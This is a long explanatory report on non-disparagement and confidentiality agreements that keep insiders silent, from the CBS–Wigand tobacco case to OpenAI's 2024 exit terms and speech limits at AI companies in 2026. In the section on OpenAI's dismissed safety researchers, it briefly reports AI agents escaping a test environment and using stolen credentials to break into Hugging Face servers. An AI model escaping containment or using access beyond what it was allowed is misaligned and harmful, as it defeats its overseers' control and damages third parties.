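Two days before the interview, CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, had announced that the Westinghouse Electric Corporation would buy the network for $5.4 billion. Executives who took part in the decision to withhold the interview stood to gain from the sale. A CBS filing listed about $1.2 million for Kaden, $1.46 million for Ober and more than $2 million for Peter Lund, who ran the broadcasting group. Tisch would get about $12 million. Shareholders approved the sale in the week of the Journal and Daily News reports.

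CBS spokesman Tom Goodman said, "The decisions were made independently of the merger." Bergman says that the merger came up at his first meeting with the lawyers, and that when Wallace raised it on 12 September, Kaden denied that it mattered. He also says that a draft of the November broadcast described the executives' financial interests, and that his superiors cut the passage after a heated meeting. But he accepts that there is no hard evidence that the money led anyone to stop the story. Kovner did not think the money had affected Kaden's judgment, and noted that she had sought a second opinion from one of the best lawyers in the field.

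The merger could have influenced the decision even if nobody was thinking about a personal payment. A multibillion-dollar lawsuit might have delayed the sale or lowered the price, which would have hurt every shareholder. The merger and the legal risk are hard to separate as explanations because the pending sale raised the potential cost of a lawsuit.

ABC's settlement of a tobacco lawsuit may also have influenced CBS. ABC had reported in 1994 that Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds controlled nicotine levels to addict smokers, and the companies brought a $10 billion lawsuit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'60 Minutes' Strikes a Match but Blows It Out*. On 21 August 1995, while Disney was buying ABC's parent company, ABC apologised for part of the report and agreed to pay legal fees that came to about $15 million. Kaden halted Bergman's work 16 days later. The Los Angeles Times wrote that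 CBS management "surely" had ABC in mind, and Kovner said he wouldn't be surprised if the settlement had influenced CBS's lawyers. Neither had direct evidence, but the timing makes the explanation plausible.

The Tisch family's tobacco business raised a different suspicion. The family controlled Loews, which owned the cigarette maker Lorillard and a controlling interest in CBS. Tisch's son Andrew ran Lorillard and was one of the seven executives whose testimony to Congress was under investigation. 60 Minutes had learned in July that Wigand would be a witness in that investigation. In late November it emerged that Loews was buying six cigarette brands from B&W, a deal that Bergman put at $35 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'Frontline' Asks* notes that the purchase overlapped with the talks to sell CBS.

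These facts gave the owners a motive to protect B&W, but nobody has shown that they acted on it. Tisch said he was not involved in the decision, and Kovner understood that Tisch stayed out of anything to do with tobacco. The conflict of interest was serious enough that CBS should have told viewers about it.

The surviving accounts best support the explanation that Kaden identified a real but untested legal risk, and that executives who were about to sell the company were reluctant to take it. Lawrence Grossman, the former president of NBC News, told Frontline that lawyers are paid to point out risks and managers to decide whether to take them. He thought that neither Hewitt nor Ober had resisted much.

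### The subpoenas and the question of liability

B&W never sued CBS for tortious interference, so no court ruled on Kaden's theory. The company did subpoena CBS for evidence in its suit against Wigand, seeking unbroadcast footage, notes, and sworn testimony from eight CBS employees, including Wallace and Safer. *CBS Rebuts Tobacco Firm Claim*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that CBS told the judge B&W did not need the material.

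In late February 1996 a New York trial court cancelled the subpoenas. New York's shield law gives journalists some protection from subpoenas, so B&W had to show that the material was highly relevant, that it was critical or necessary to the case, and that no other source could provide it. The Reporters Committee reports that B&W failed the second test, and that the court thought B&W could get the information from Wigand instead. The court also cited the "strong public interest in safeguarding a viable free press".

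Four judges of the New York Appellate Division upheld the decision in June on narrower grounds. They accepted that the material was highly relevant, but said B&W had offered only a "vague assertion" that it needed more documents to calculate its damages. They did not decide whether B&W could get the information elsewhere.

CBS won both rulings as a non-party to B&W's case against Wigand. The rulings show that a company may struggle to search a journalist's files, but not how CBS would have fared if B&W had sued it.

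Legal scholars have mostly thought that CBS would have won. Chasteen concluded that the First Amendment gives the press significant protection against such claims, and proposed a clearer rule under which journalists would not be liable for gathering information on matters of public concern unless they meant to harm the company or compete with it. However, Peltz-Steele and Booth (2014), in *In Tort Pursuit of Mass Media*, found direct liability unlikely on facts like those of the 60 Minutes case but thought that claims based on a publisher's association with its source "might well succeed". They argued that the risk grows as the publisher becomes more entangled with an unscrupulous source.

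A later decision favoured the press. The New York Times had used documents from Mary Trump, Donald Trump's niece, who was subject to confidentiality terms in a family settlement. Donald Trump sued the newspaper and others for $100 million, alleging tortious interference and related wrongs. The court held that the claims against The Times failed "as a matter of constitutional law", according to a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

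Companies have kept trying the argument anyway. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *MSG revives legal theory that once haunted 60 Minutes* describes Madison Square Garden's suit against the magazine Wired, which had relied on sources with confidentiality agreements. One of the defendants sits on the foundation's board, so the foundation is not a neutral observer. Goodale had warned after the CBS affair that other companies' lawyers would see that the media took such claims seriously.

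### When the insider is willing and the publisher is not

The public first read Wigand's accusations under his name 15 weeks after he made them on camera. His own conditions and Bergman's unfinished checks caused some of that delay, but CBS's order to stop reporting had nothing to do with Wigand's willingness to speak.

An outsider who hears nothing therefore has to consider publishers as well as insiders. Suppose a company is hiding a hazard, an insider has a 60 per cent chance of going to a journalist, and the journalist's employer then has a 50 per cent chance of publishing the story. The public has only a 30 per cent chance of hearing about the hazard. A gag agreement can lower both the insider's and the publisher's probabilities, because the company could sue the insider for breach of contract and the publisher for interfering with that contract.

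Kovner was optimistic that important information gets out anyway, and Wigand's did. The Journal published an article with his help in October, while CBS was withholding his interview, and the Daily News printed his accusations in November. One publisher's caution matters less when a source can go to several others. But the Journal could not tell readers that a former head of research had helped with its article, and the Daily News depended on a leak.

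Wigand's case is also unusual because outsiders found out that CBS had decided to drop the interview. If the Times had not reported the decision on 9 November, someone studying the tobacco industry could not have told a withheld interview from one that never took place. Any count of withheld interviews will miss the ones that never leaked.

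## What did OpenAI's exit agreements demand, and how were they withdrawn?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the terms secret. In return, it let them keep equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the arrangement in two reports for the news site Vox, and OpenAI withdrew much of it within a week of the first one.

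### The equity terms

OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell shares on a stock exchange. It paid them partly in units, which are stakes in a holding company called Aestas and carry a claim on future profits. In her second report, published in Vox, Piper put OpenAI's value at about $80 billion and wrote that employees often expected equity to make up most of their pay.

The rules for these units appear in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). An employee's units normally vested over four years, a quarter of them after the first year and the rest month by month. Employees at most technology companies assume that vested equity is theirs for good. At OpenAI, the company kept several powers over it:

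- A former employee who did not sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days of leaving would lose all their units.
- OpenAI could cancel the units of someone it had removed as a unit holder, for instance because it judged in good faith that keeping that person would be "materially adverse" to its interests.
- OpenAI could buy a former employee's units at fair market value whenever it chose, even if the person did not want to sell.
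- OpenAI decided who could take part in tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff turn units into cash. Any other sale needed its consent.

Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the units of anyone it dismissed. The published text allows cancellation only on a few specific grounds. But "materially adverse" is vague, and former employees had some reason to fear that OpenAI would apply it to a critic.

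The 60-day rule mattered most. In a general release of claims, an employee normally gives up the right to sue over past events, such as an unpaid bonus, so even a careful reader of the Aestas agreement could have expected to sign nothing more than that. But the agreement also let OpenAI insist on a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI used this wording to add promises about future speech. It withdrew those promises before any court had decided whether the wording allowed them.

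### The letter and the General Release

The leaked exit papers from OpenAI (2024) begin with a letter confirming the employee's resignation. Most of it is routine and covers final pay, health insurance and the return of key cards and laptops. In one sentence, OpenAI told the employee to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In the same letter, OpenAI also declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" from the last day of work, which started the 60-day period in the Aestas agreement.

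The contract that departing employees were to sign was a separate document called the General Release. Signers released the company from every legal claim they could lawfully waive, including claims they did not yet know about and claims under whistleblower laws.

Signers also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI that were "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation. The promise also covered statements about the company's officers, directors, investors and lawyers. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described it as a lifelong ban because it had no end date. Because the agreement listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, it appears to have covered true criticism as well as false.

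Another clause required signers to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". They could tell their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but they were liable if any of those people told someone else. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The clause protects the terms and does not mention the agreement's existence, but in practice the difference is small, because anyone who says they have promised not to criticise OpenAI has disclosed a term.

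The General Release made exceptions that let signers give information to state and federal agencies and take part in their investigations, though whistleblowers later complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. Signers could also obey a court order to speak, but they then had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly in writing, much as Wigand had to tell B&W when congressional investigators contacted him.

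If a signer broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back the units and seek legal costs, an injunction and damages with no upper limit. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that a former employee who wrote one critical blog post might in principle owe more than they owned. Most disputes would have gone to private arbitration in San Francisco, so the public might never have learned of them.

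### Why earned equity was unusual leverage

The General Release lists only one thing the employee would get in exchange for all these promises, which was to "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". It includes no severance pay or other new benefit.

Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in vested units. Under an ordinary separation agreement, the company might offer three months' pay, or $75,000, for a promise of silence. The engineer could decline and be no poorer. Under OpenAI's terms, declining would have put at risk the $2 million the engineer had already earned.

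B&W had put similar pressure on Wigand by withholding benefits it had already promised him, but it did this to one man during a lawsuit, while OpenAI included the condition in its standard paperwork.

Piper noted that putting vested equity at risk was also unusual in Silicon Valley. She asked four employment law experts about OpenAI's conduct, and one, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

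Former employees remained under pressure after signing. Those who could not yet sell still held units that OpenAI could try to recover after a breach, and they stood to lose more as the company grew. Owning part of OpenAI also gave them a reason to avoid damaging the company, even without a gag agreement.

### Short deadlines and blocked sales

OpenAI's letter gave people 60 days to sign, but the General Release became void if they did not sign it within seven. In two cases that Vox reviewed, former employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer or study the papers, and OpenAI resisted. A representative told one of them that the company required a signature within seven days. Another representative wrote that not signing "could impact your equity", and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

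A week is little time for a departing employee to find an employment lawyer, have the lawyer read a 25-section contract alongside the Aestas agreement, and decide whether to risk a large part of their savings. Signers of the General Release nevertheless had to confirm that they were acting voluntarily and "without any duress".

Most people signed. After one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers with a different warning, that people who did not sign would be unable to take part in future tender offers or other chances to sell.

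The threat of exclusion from tender offers was nearly as serious as cancellation. Owners of units in a private company need to sell them to get money from them, and OpenAI controlled the sales. A person excluded from every tender offer would still own the units but be unable to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

When Vox asked about this tactic, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This addressed people who had joined a competitor, but not people who had refused to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning.

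### How the terms became public

The secrecy clause made the General Release hard to expose, because the people who knew most about it had promised not to describe it. For its terms to become public, someone had to refuse to sign or risk breaking the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in spring 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote publicly that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans). He also disclosed that he had given up his equity by refusing, and estimated that it would have made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

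He explained that he refused because he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. His choice shows how much the agreement could cost even someone with no immediate plan to speak. Most people in his position would have had to weigh a guaranteed loss against a freedom they might never use.

Public interest grew in mid-May, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned within days of a major product launch. The two led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems that are smarter than people. Sutskever posted a friendly farewell. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and observers speculated whether the pair were protesting a dangerous secret project. A few days later Leike explained that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture of safety.

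Piper published her first report on 17 May. She had seen the exit agreement and gave it as the reason former staff were saying so little. Her second report, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and Vox published the most important ones. Kokotajlo had shown that a person could lose equity by refusing to sign, but the documents were stronger evidence because readers could check the terms themselves and OpenAI could not dismiss them as one man's misunderstanding.

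### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The documents that Vox published four days later made that statement harder to accept. All three signatures on the signature page of the Aestas agreement are Altman's. He signed once for the OpenAI company that managed the units and twice, under a power of attorney, for the people who held them. Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, and Jason Kwon, identified as general counsel, signed the letter to departing staff. According to Vox, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed the General Release.

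Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. The documents show only that he was formally responsible and could have known. Chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading every clause, and the 60-day rule is on page 51 of the Aestas agreement. Altman's wording is also ambiguous, because "this" could refer to the clause or to the way his staff were using it against people who were leaving. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the document he had signed.

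Kwon's signature is more telling, because the letter is short and states the condition on vested units in one plain sentence. In a message to employees that leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. The representative who described the threat as "by the book" evidently regarded it as normal policy, though perhaps nobody senior had thought about how the separate documents worked together.

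Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of these practices and how far he was involved in them. Markov was one of twelve former employees who asked a federal court in April 2025 to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He may have heard what Altman told staff, but by the time of the filing he worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His declaration adds an insider's judgment to the evidence of the signatures, but it doesn't establish what Altman knew.

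### Did OpenAI ever cancel anyone's equity?

OpenAI has consistently said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. After Piper's first report, a spokesperson told her this and added that the company would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson about that, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

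Neither of Piper's reports names anyone whose units OpenAI had formally cancelled. Kokotajlo had accepted the loss of his equity, but OpenAI may not yet have carried it out. He left in the spring, and the Aestas agreement allowed 60 days for signing, so his deadline had probably not passed when OpenAI changed its policy.

The company's claim is therefore plausible, but it reveals little about whether the threat kept people quiet, because a company has almost nobody to punish if nearly everyone signs. The former employees who gave in did not know that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units, and its representatives were telling them that their equity was at risk.

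### The withdrawal

In his first apology, Altman wrote that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and he would fix it. This put the burden on former staff to come forward, and some might have hesitated to let the chief executive know they wanted the freedom to criticise him.

On 22 and 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the main assurance, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement. The company also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing non-disparagement obligations, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI would also not enforce non-solicitation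 terms, which typically restrict former employees from recruiting old colleagues.

The table compares the main terms with OpenAI's position after the memo.

| Term | Where it appeared | Position after 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not criticising OpenAI | General Release | Withdrawn, except where the promise was mutual |
| Losing vested units for not signing | Aestas agreement and letter | OpenAI promised not to cancel units |
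| Not recruiting OpenAI's staff | General Release | OpenAI said it would not enforce this |
| Keeping the exit terms secret | General Release | OpenAI's public statement did not mention it |
| Giving up legal claims | General Release | OpenAI's public statement did not mention it |
| Keeping company information confidential | Hiring agreement and General Release | Still in force |
| OpenAI choosing who may sell units | Aestas agreement | OpenAI's public statement did not mention it |

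In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. OpenAI had an understandable reason to exclude these agreements from the release, since it might otherwise have freed former employees to attack it while remaining bound itself. But people who can negotiate such a promise tend to be senior, and senior people are more likely to know about serious problems. Piper later wrote that the exception covered Sutskever, and probably also the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. If so, OpenAI released many junior staff while some of its best-informed former employees remained bound.

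It was also hard to check how many people OpenAI had released. Bloomberg described them as "a majority of past employees". Few prominent former staff publicly confirmed their release, so some observers suspected that OpenAI had quietly left out the people it most feared. Piper thought this unlikely, because about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the change told her that OpenAI had released them, and nobody had contacted her to say otherwise. She wrote that people who had signed before 2019 did not always receive the memo but could get a release by asking. These accounts are fairly good evidence that the release was broad, though they come from people willing to talk to a reporter.

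A larger problem was that OpenAI still controlled sales of its equity. When Vox published its second report, the company had not promised to let critics or people who refused to sign take part in tender offers. A former employee could now criticise OpenAI without breaching the non-disparagement clause, but might still worry about being unable to sell as a result.

### What stayed confidential

The memo left in place the ordinary confidentiality agreements that OpenAI staff sign when they join. Under the General Release, these agreements "remain in full force and effect". The exit papers define protected information broadly, covering trade secrets, data and computer programs as well as policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". A former employee needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it.

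Even Kokotajlo, who signed nothing when he left, said he was not completely free to speak because of what he had signed when he joined. He could criticise OpenAI but could not safely support the criticism with unpublished test results or accounts of internal meetings.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. This is roughly what to expect when a company withdraws a non-disparagement agreement but keeps a confidentiality agreement. People can criticise the company, but they have to leave out much of the evidence that would help outsiders judge whether the criticism is fair.

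### What outsiders could not have known

In early 2024, an outsider could have noticed that many people had left OpenAI and few had criticised it. The outsider would probably have guessed that they had signed confidentiality agreements, as most technology workers do. Since those agreements would not explain why former staff avoided even general criticism, the natural explanation was that most of them had no serious complaint.

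OpenAI used equity that departing employees had already earned to get them to agree to stay silent, and those who signed also had to promise to keep the terms secret. Looking at more departures would not have revealed this, because the same standard agreement could explain many quiet resignations as well as one.

Fortune (2024) quotes a former employee who left a little over a year before the agreements became public. The person had signed a non-disparagement agreement, and a promise not to disclose it, "for no other reason" than to avoid a loss. Until then, outsiders could not have distinguished this person's silence from that of a contented former employee. Asking would not have helped, because an honest explanation would have broken the agreement.

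## How free are AI company staff to speak in 2026?

AI researchers criticised their employers openly and often in 2026, and at least one knowingly broke a lifetime non-disparagement agreement to do so. What their contracts still forbid varies by company, and sometimes by when a person joined or left. The table shows the situation in early December 2026. It separates companies' announcements from reported contract terms, because an announcement may not change a contract signed years earlier.

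| Company | What the company has announced | Reported contract terms | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2024 it dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released most former staff | Confidentiality agreements and mutual non-disparagement agreements remain | Who still has a mutual agreement |
| Google DeepMind | It won't enforce its clause against people who have left, and new contracts have no ban after employment | A lifetime ban on criticism in existing UK contracts | How many people signed, and whether staff elsewhere did |
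| Anthropic | It won't use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns | Older severance agreements, and some contracts outside the US, contained such terms | How many people signed |
| Meta | It disputes a former executive's book and her legal case | That executive's severance agreement included non-disparagement | What its AI researchers sign |
| xAI | No comparable promise is known | No well-documented terms | Nearly everything |

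### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London in May 2023 as a research engineer, working on using AI to send electricity through power grids more efficiently. During her maternity leave she grew concerned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. When she returned in August 2025, she tried to raise the contract with her team. She told Breese (*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026) that a senior manager refused to put it on a meeting's agenda, and that links she posted internally disappeared if they contained the word "genocide".

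In late April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse it. She stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, took sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October.

Liguori's contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she did so in a published resignation letter and a series of interviews. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) reports that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but said that "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company is worth about $3.5 trillion, so she could not have matched its spending on lawyers.

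Liguori spoke about the military use of AI and did not accuse Google of concealing a dangerous model or a failed safety test. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with the researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Her resignation letter called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea", but this was an opinion about where the technology is heading and disclosed no secret. She also told Ette Media that the greatest danger may come when AI works exactly as its makers intend (*'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026).

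She had not worked on either contract, and much of what she criticised was already in the news, so the non-disparagement clause restricted her far more than a confidentiality agreement would have.

Her resignation led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. The Washington Post examined one of these contracts, interviewed two employees and published its findings on 3 November, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion about the clause, and Wilkins reports that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

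It is uncertain how much the clause had kept people quiet before then. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher whose post Ette Media reproduces, wrote on 21 October that staff were "scared to speak out" about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. That was probably true of some, but people who had to look up whether they had signed the clause cannot have stayed silent mainly because of it. They may have had nothing to say, worried about their jobs, or assumed that a confidentiality agreement covered everything.

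The clause also worked differently from OpenAI's 2024 exit terms. Many DeepMind staff accepted it on joining, before they knew of anything they might want to criticise. Nobody has reported that Google tied the clause to vested equity. Staff risked a lawsuit, or dismissal if they still worked there.

### A promise not to enforce

In the first week of November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. Google has also changed its contracts for new staff. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google removed the agreement from new contracts altogether. Radar Digital reports that Google removed only the part that extended the ban beyond employment. This narrower account is more likely to be right, since IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest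 Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) also refers only to post-employment restrictions. If so, new hires may still be unable to criticise Google while they work there.

Existing contracts have not changed, and staff want Google to delete the clause from those too. Google has said it won't sue, but the promise remains in the contract, so employees depend on Google to keep its word. If Google and an employee agreed to delete the clause, or Google signed a binding release, the employee would no longer be bound by it.

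English law gives some protection to people who rely on such an assurance. In the classic case, *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), a landlord had agreed to halve the rent on a block of flats because the war had left many of them empty. The judge, Alfred Denning, thought the landlord could not later demand the rent it had given up in those years, but could charge the full rent again once the flats had filled. A former DeepMind employee who criticised Google relying on the executive's statement would probably have a similar defence. By the same reasoning, Google might be able to withdraw its assurance for future criticism by giving notice.

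Accounts of Google's assurance vary. Breese reports that Google "will not enforce" the clause against people who leave. Radar Digital reports that Google does not apply the restriction to former employees, and The A.V. Club reports that it doesn't plan to apply it. The difference matters because a former employee could rely more on a commitment about the future than on a description of current practice or plans.

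The assurance also does not cover current Google employees. An engineer who sees a problem at DeepMind today would have to resign before it applied, and would then lose access to further evidence. Google says that staff can raise safety concerns through internal channels, and a spokesperson told The Washington Post, "We’ve always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Liguori's account of trying to discuss Project Nimbus is a reason to doubt that these channels work well for every subject, though it comes from one person and concerns one dispute.

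A clause left in a contract could also worry a publisher, as Wigand's agreement worried CBS in 1995. As far as public accounts show, Google's assurance to its staff did not mention journalists. A company that had publicly promised to tolerate criticism would have a weak case against a newspaper that printed it, but deleting the clause would remove any doubt.

The new contracts will take years to have much effect on what the public hears. Someone who joined DeepMind in November 2026 may not leave until 2029 or later. Until then, most people who leave will have signed the old terms, and their freedom to criticise Google will depend on the executive's statement.

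### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI withdrew its standard non-disparagement clause in 2024 but kept its confidentiality rules. Around 1 October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly breaking them.

The dismissals followed a serious safety incident. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a detailed report in late August. Korbak has said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation.

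According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI first told The Wall Street Journal that the three people it had dismissed had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which it did not name. On 9 October the company added that an investigation had found a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

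The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they also posted publicly. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) summarises their complaint as being that they were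 punished for being outspoken.

Korbak and Balesni do not deny that they communicated with people outside OpenAI. Both say that doing so was part of their work, and Balesni says he took precautions. They and OpenAI disagree about whether they went beyond what the company had authorised, and whether it would have dismissed them for it if they had been less critical.

Nobody outside the dispute can settle this without seeing what they shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such details, which could help a competitor or an attacker, but an investigator studying how AI agents escaped from a test might also need them. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar disclosures unrelated to safety.

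The dismissals probably discourage disclosure even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A researcher who talks to an outside evaluator now knows that a mistake about what is confidential can get them fired. The cautious response is to withhold more, including information the company would have been willing to release. Researchers can take little reassurance from the law, since Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations.

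OpenAI has since set up authorised ways for outsiders to get information. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, it announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These groups can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI decides what counts as confidential, can redact it, and can ask them to delay publication. An employee who talks to an assessor within the agreed scope should face less risk than Korbak did.

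The aftermath also suggests that withdrawing the non-disparagement clause made a difference. Within days, the three researchers named OpenAI and accused it of putting its interests ahead of safety. Anyone who had signed the old General Release would have risked their vested equity by saying that. The public does not know whether OpenAI offered the three any agreement when they left. Their letter did not include the disputed material, so readers could not check the accusation.

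### Anthropic's old severance terms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also used non-disparagement agreements in the past. In mid-2024, soon after the OpenAI disclosures, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote on the forum that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise.

In a July 2024 reply on the forum, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with the company's mission, and that it had begun removing the terms from its standard agreements in June. He also said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, which made its terms much less coercive than OpenAI's.

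McCandlish promised that people who had already signed agreements could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce those agreements against anyone raising concerns about safety at the company. In October 2024 Anthropic put a similar commitment into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models. Under that version of the policy, any non-disparagement clause Anthropic offered had to leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

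The second promise has the same weakness as Google's, because it leaves old agreements in place and relies on people trusting the company. It also covers only safety. Someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of customers would have to work out whether that counted as a safety concern, and might decide to say nothing.

Permission to disclose an agreement also helps outsiders interpret silence. A reporter can ask a former Anthropic employee whether they have a non-disparagement agreement, and the employee is free to answer. If they say no, at least that kind of contract does not explain their silence. Former OpenAI staff were not free to answer that question before May 2024.

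### Meta and xAI

The best-known dispute at Meta involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy executive. She left the company, then called Facebook, in 2017 with a severance agreement that included a non-disparagement clause. She later published *Careless People*, a memoir highly critical of the company. In March 2025, an arbitrator ordered her, at Meta's request, to stop promoting the book.

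The restriction still affects what Wynn-Williams says. In November 2026 she gave the annual Orwell lecture in London and said she could not discuss her own case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, she argued that AI insiders need protection from such contracts because "The people who know are on the inside." Meta disputes her book and her legal case.

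Her case shows that a large technology company will sometimes enforce a non-disparagement agreement years after an employee has left. It gave DeepMind staff who worried about their own clause a recent example of what could happen to them, and Google had not yet told them that it would act differently. The case reveals little about what Meta's AI researchers sign now, since she left nine years ago.

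Much less is public about xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, and its contracts and exit policies have not received the scrutiny that OpenAI's did. Outsiders therefore have little basis for treating its former staff's silence as reassuring or for assuming that a contract explains it.

### Who spoke in 2026, and under what terms

Several researchers resigned in autumn 2026 and gave their reasons publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it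 slows down when it needs to.

Neither man is publicly known to have a non-disparagement agreement, and the 2024 changes at both companies make one unlikely. Both almost certainly still have confidentiality obligations. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports, so he would know what the company had left out of them, and a confidentiality agreement would normally cover those omissions.

Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned from Google DeepMind in September. Kanchwala reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Chughtai warned that AI may be advancing faster than research on controlling it, and that Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. It is unknown whether either had signed the lifetime clause. Even if they had, they might have been able to say much of this without breaching it, because a warning about the whole industry does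 not necessarily disparage Google. A non-disparagement agreement restricts former employees most when the danger comes from something their own employer has done.

Alex Turner's essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a months-long campaign inside the company against an unrestricted military contract. After federal officers killed two people in January 2026, Turner first tried to stop Google from selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He recounts a lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon. He also sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, before Google signed the deal.

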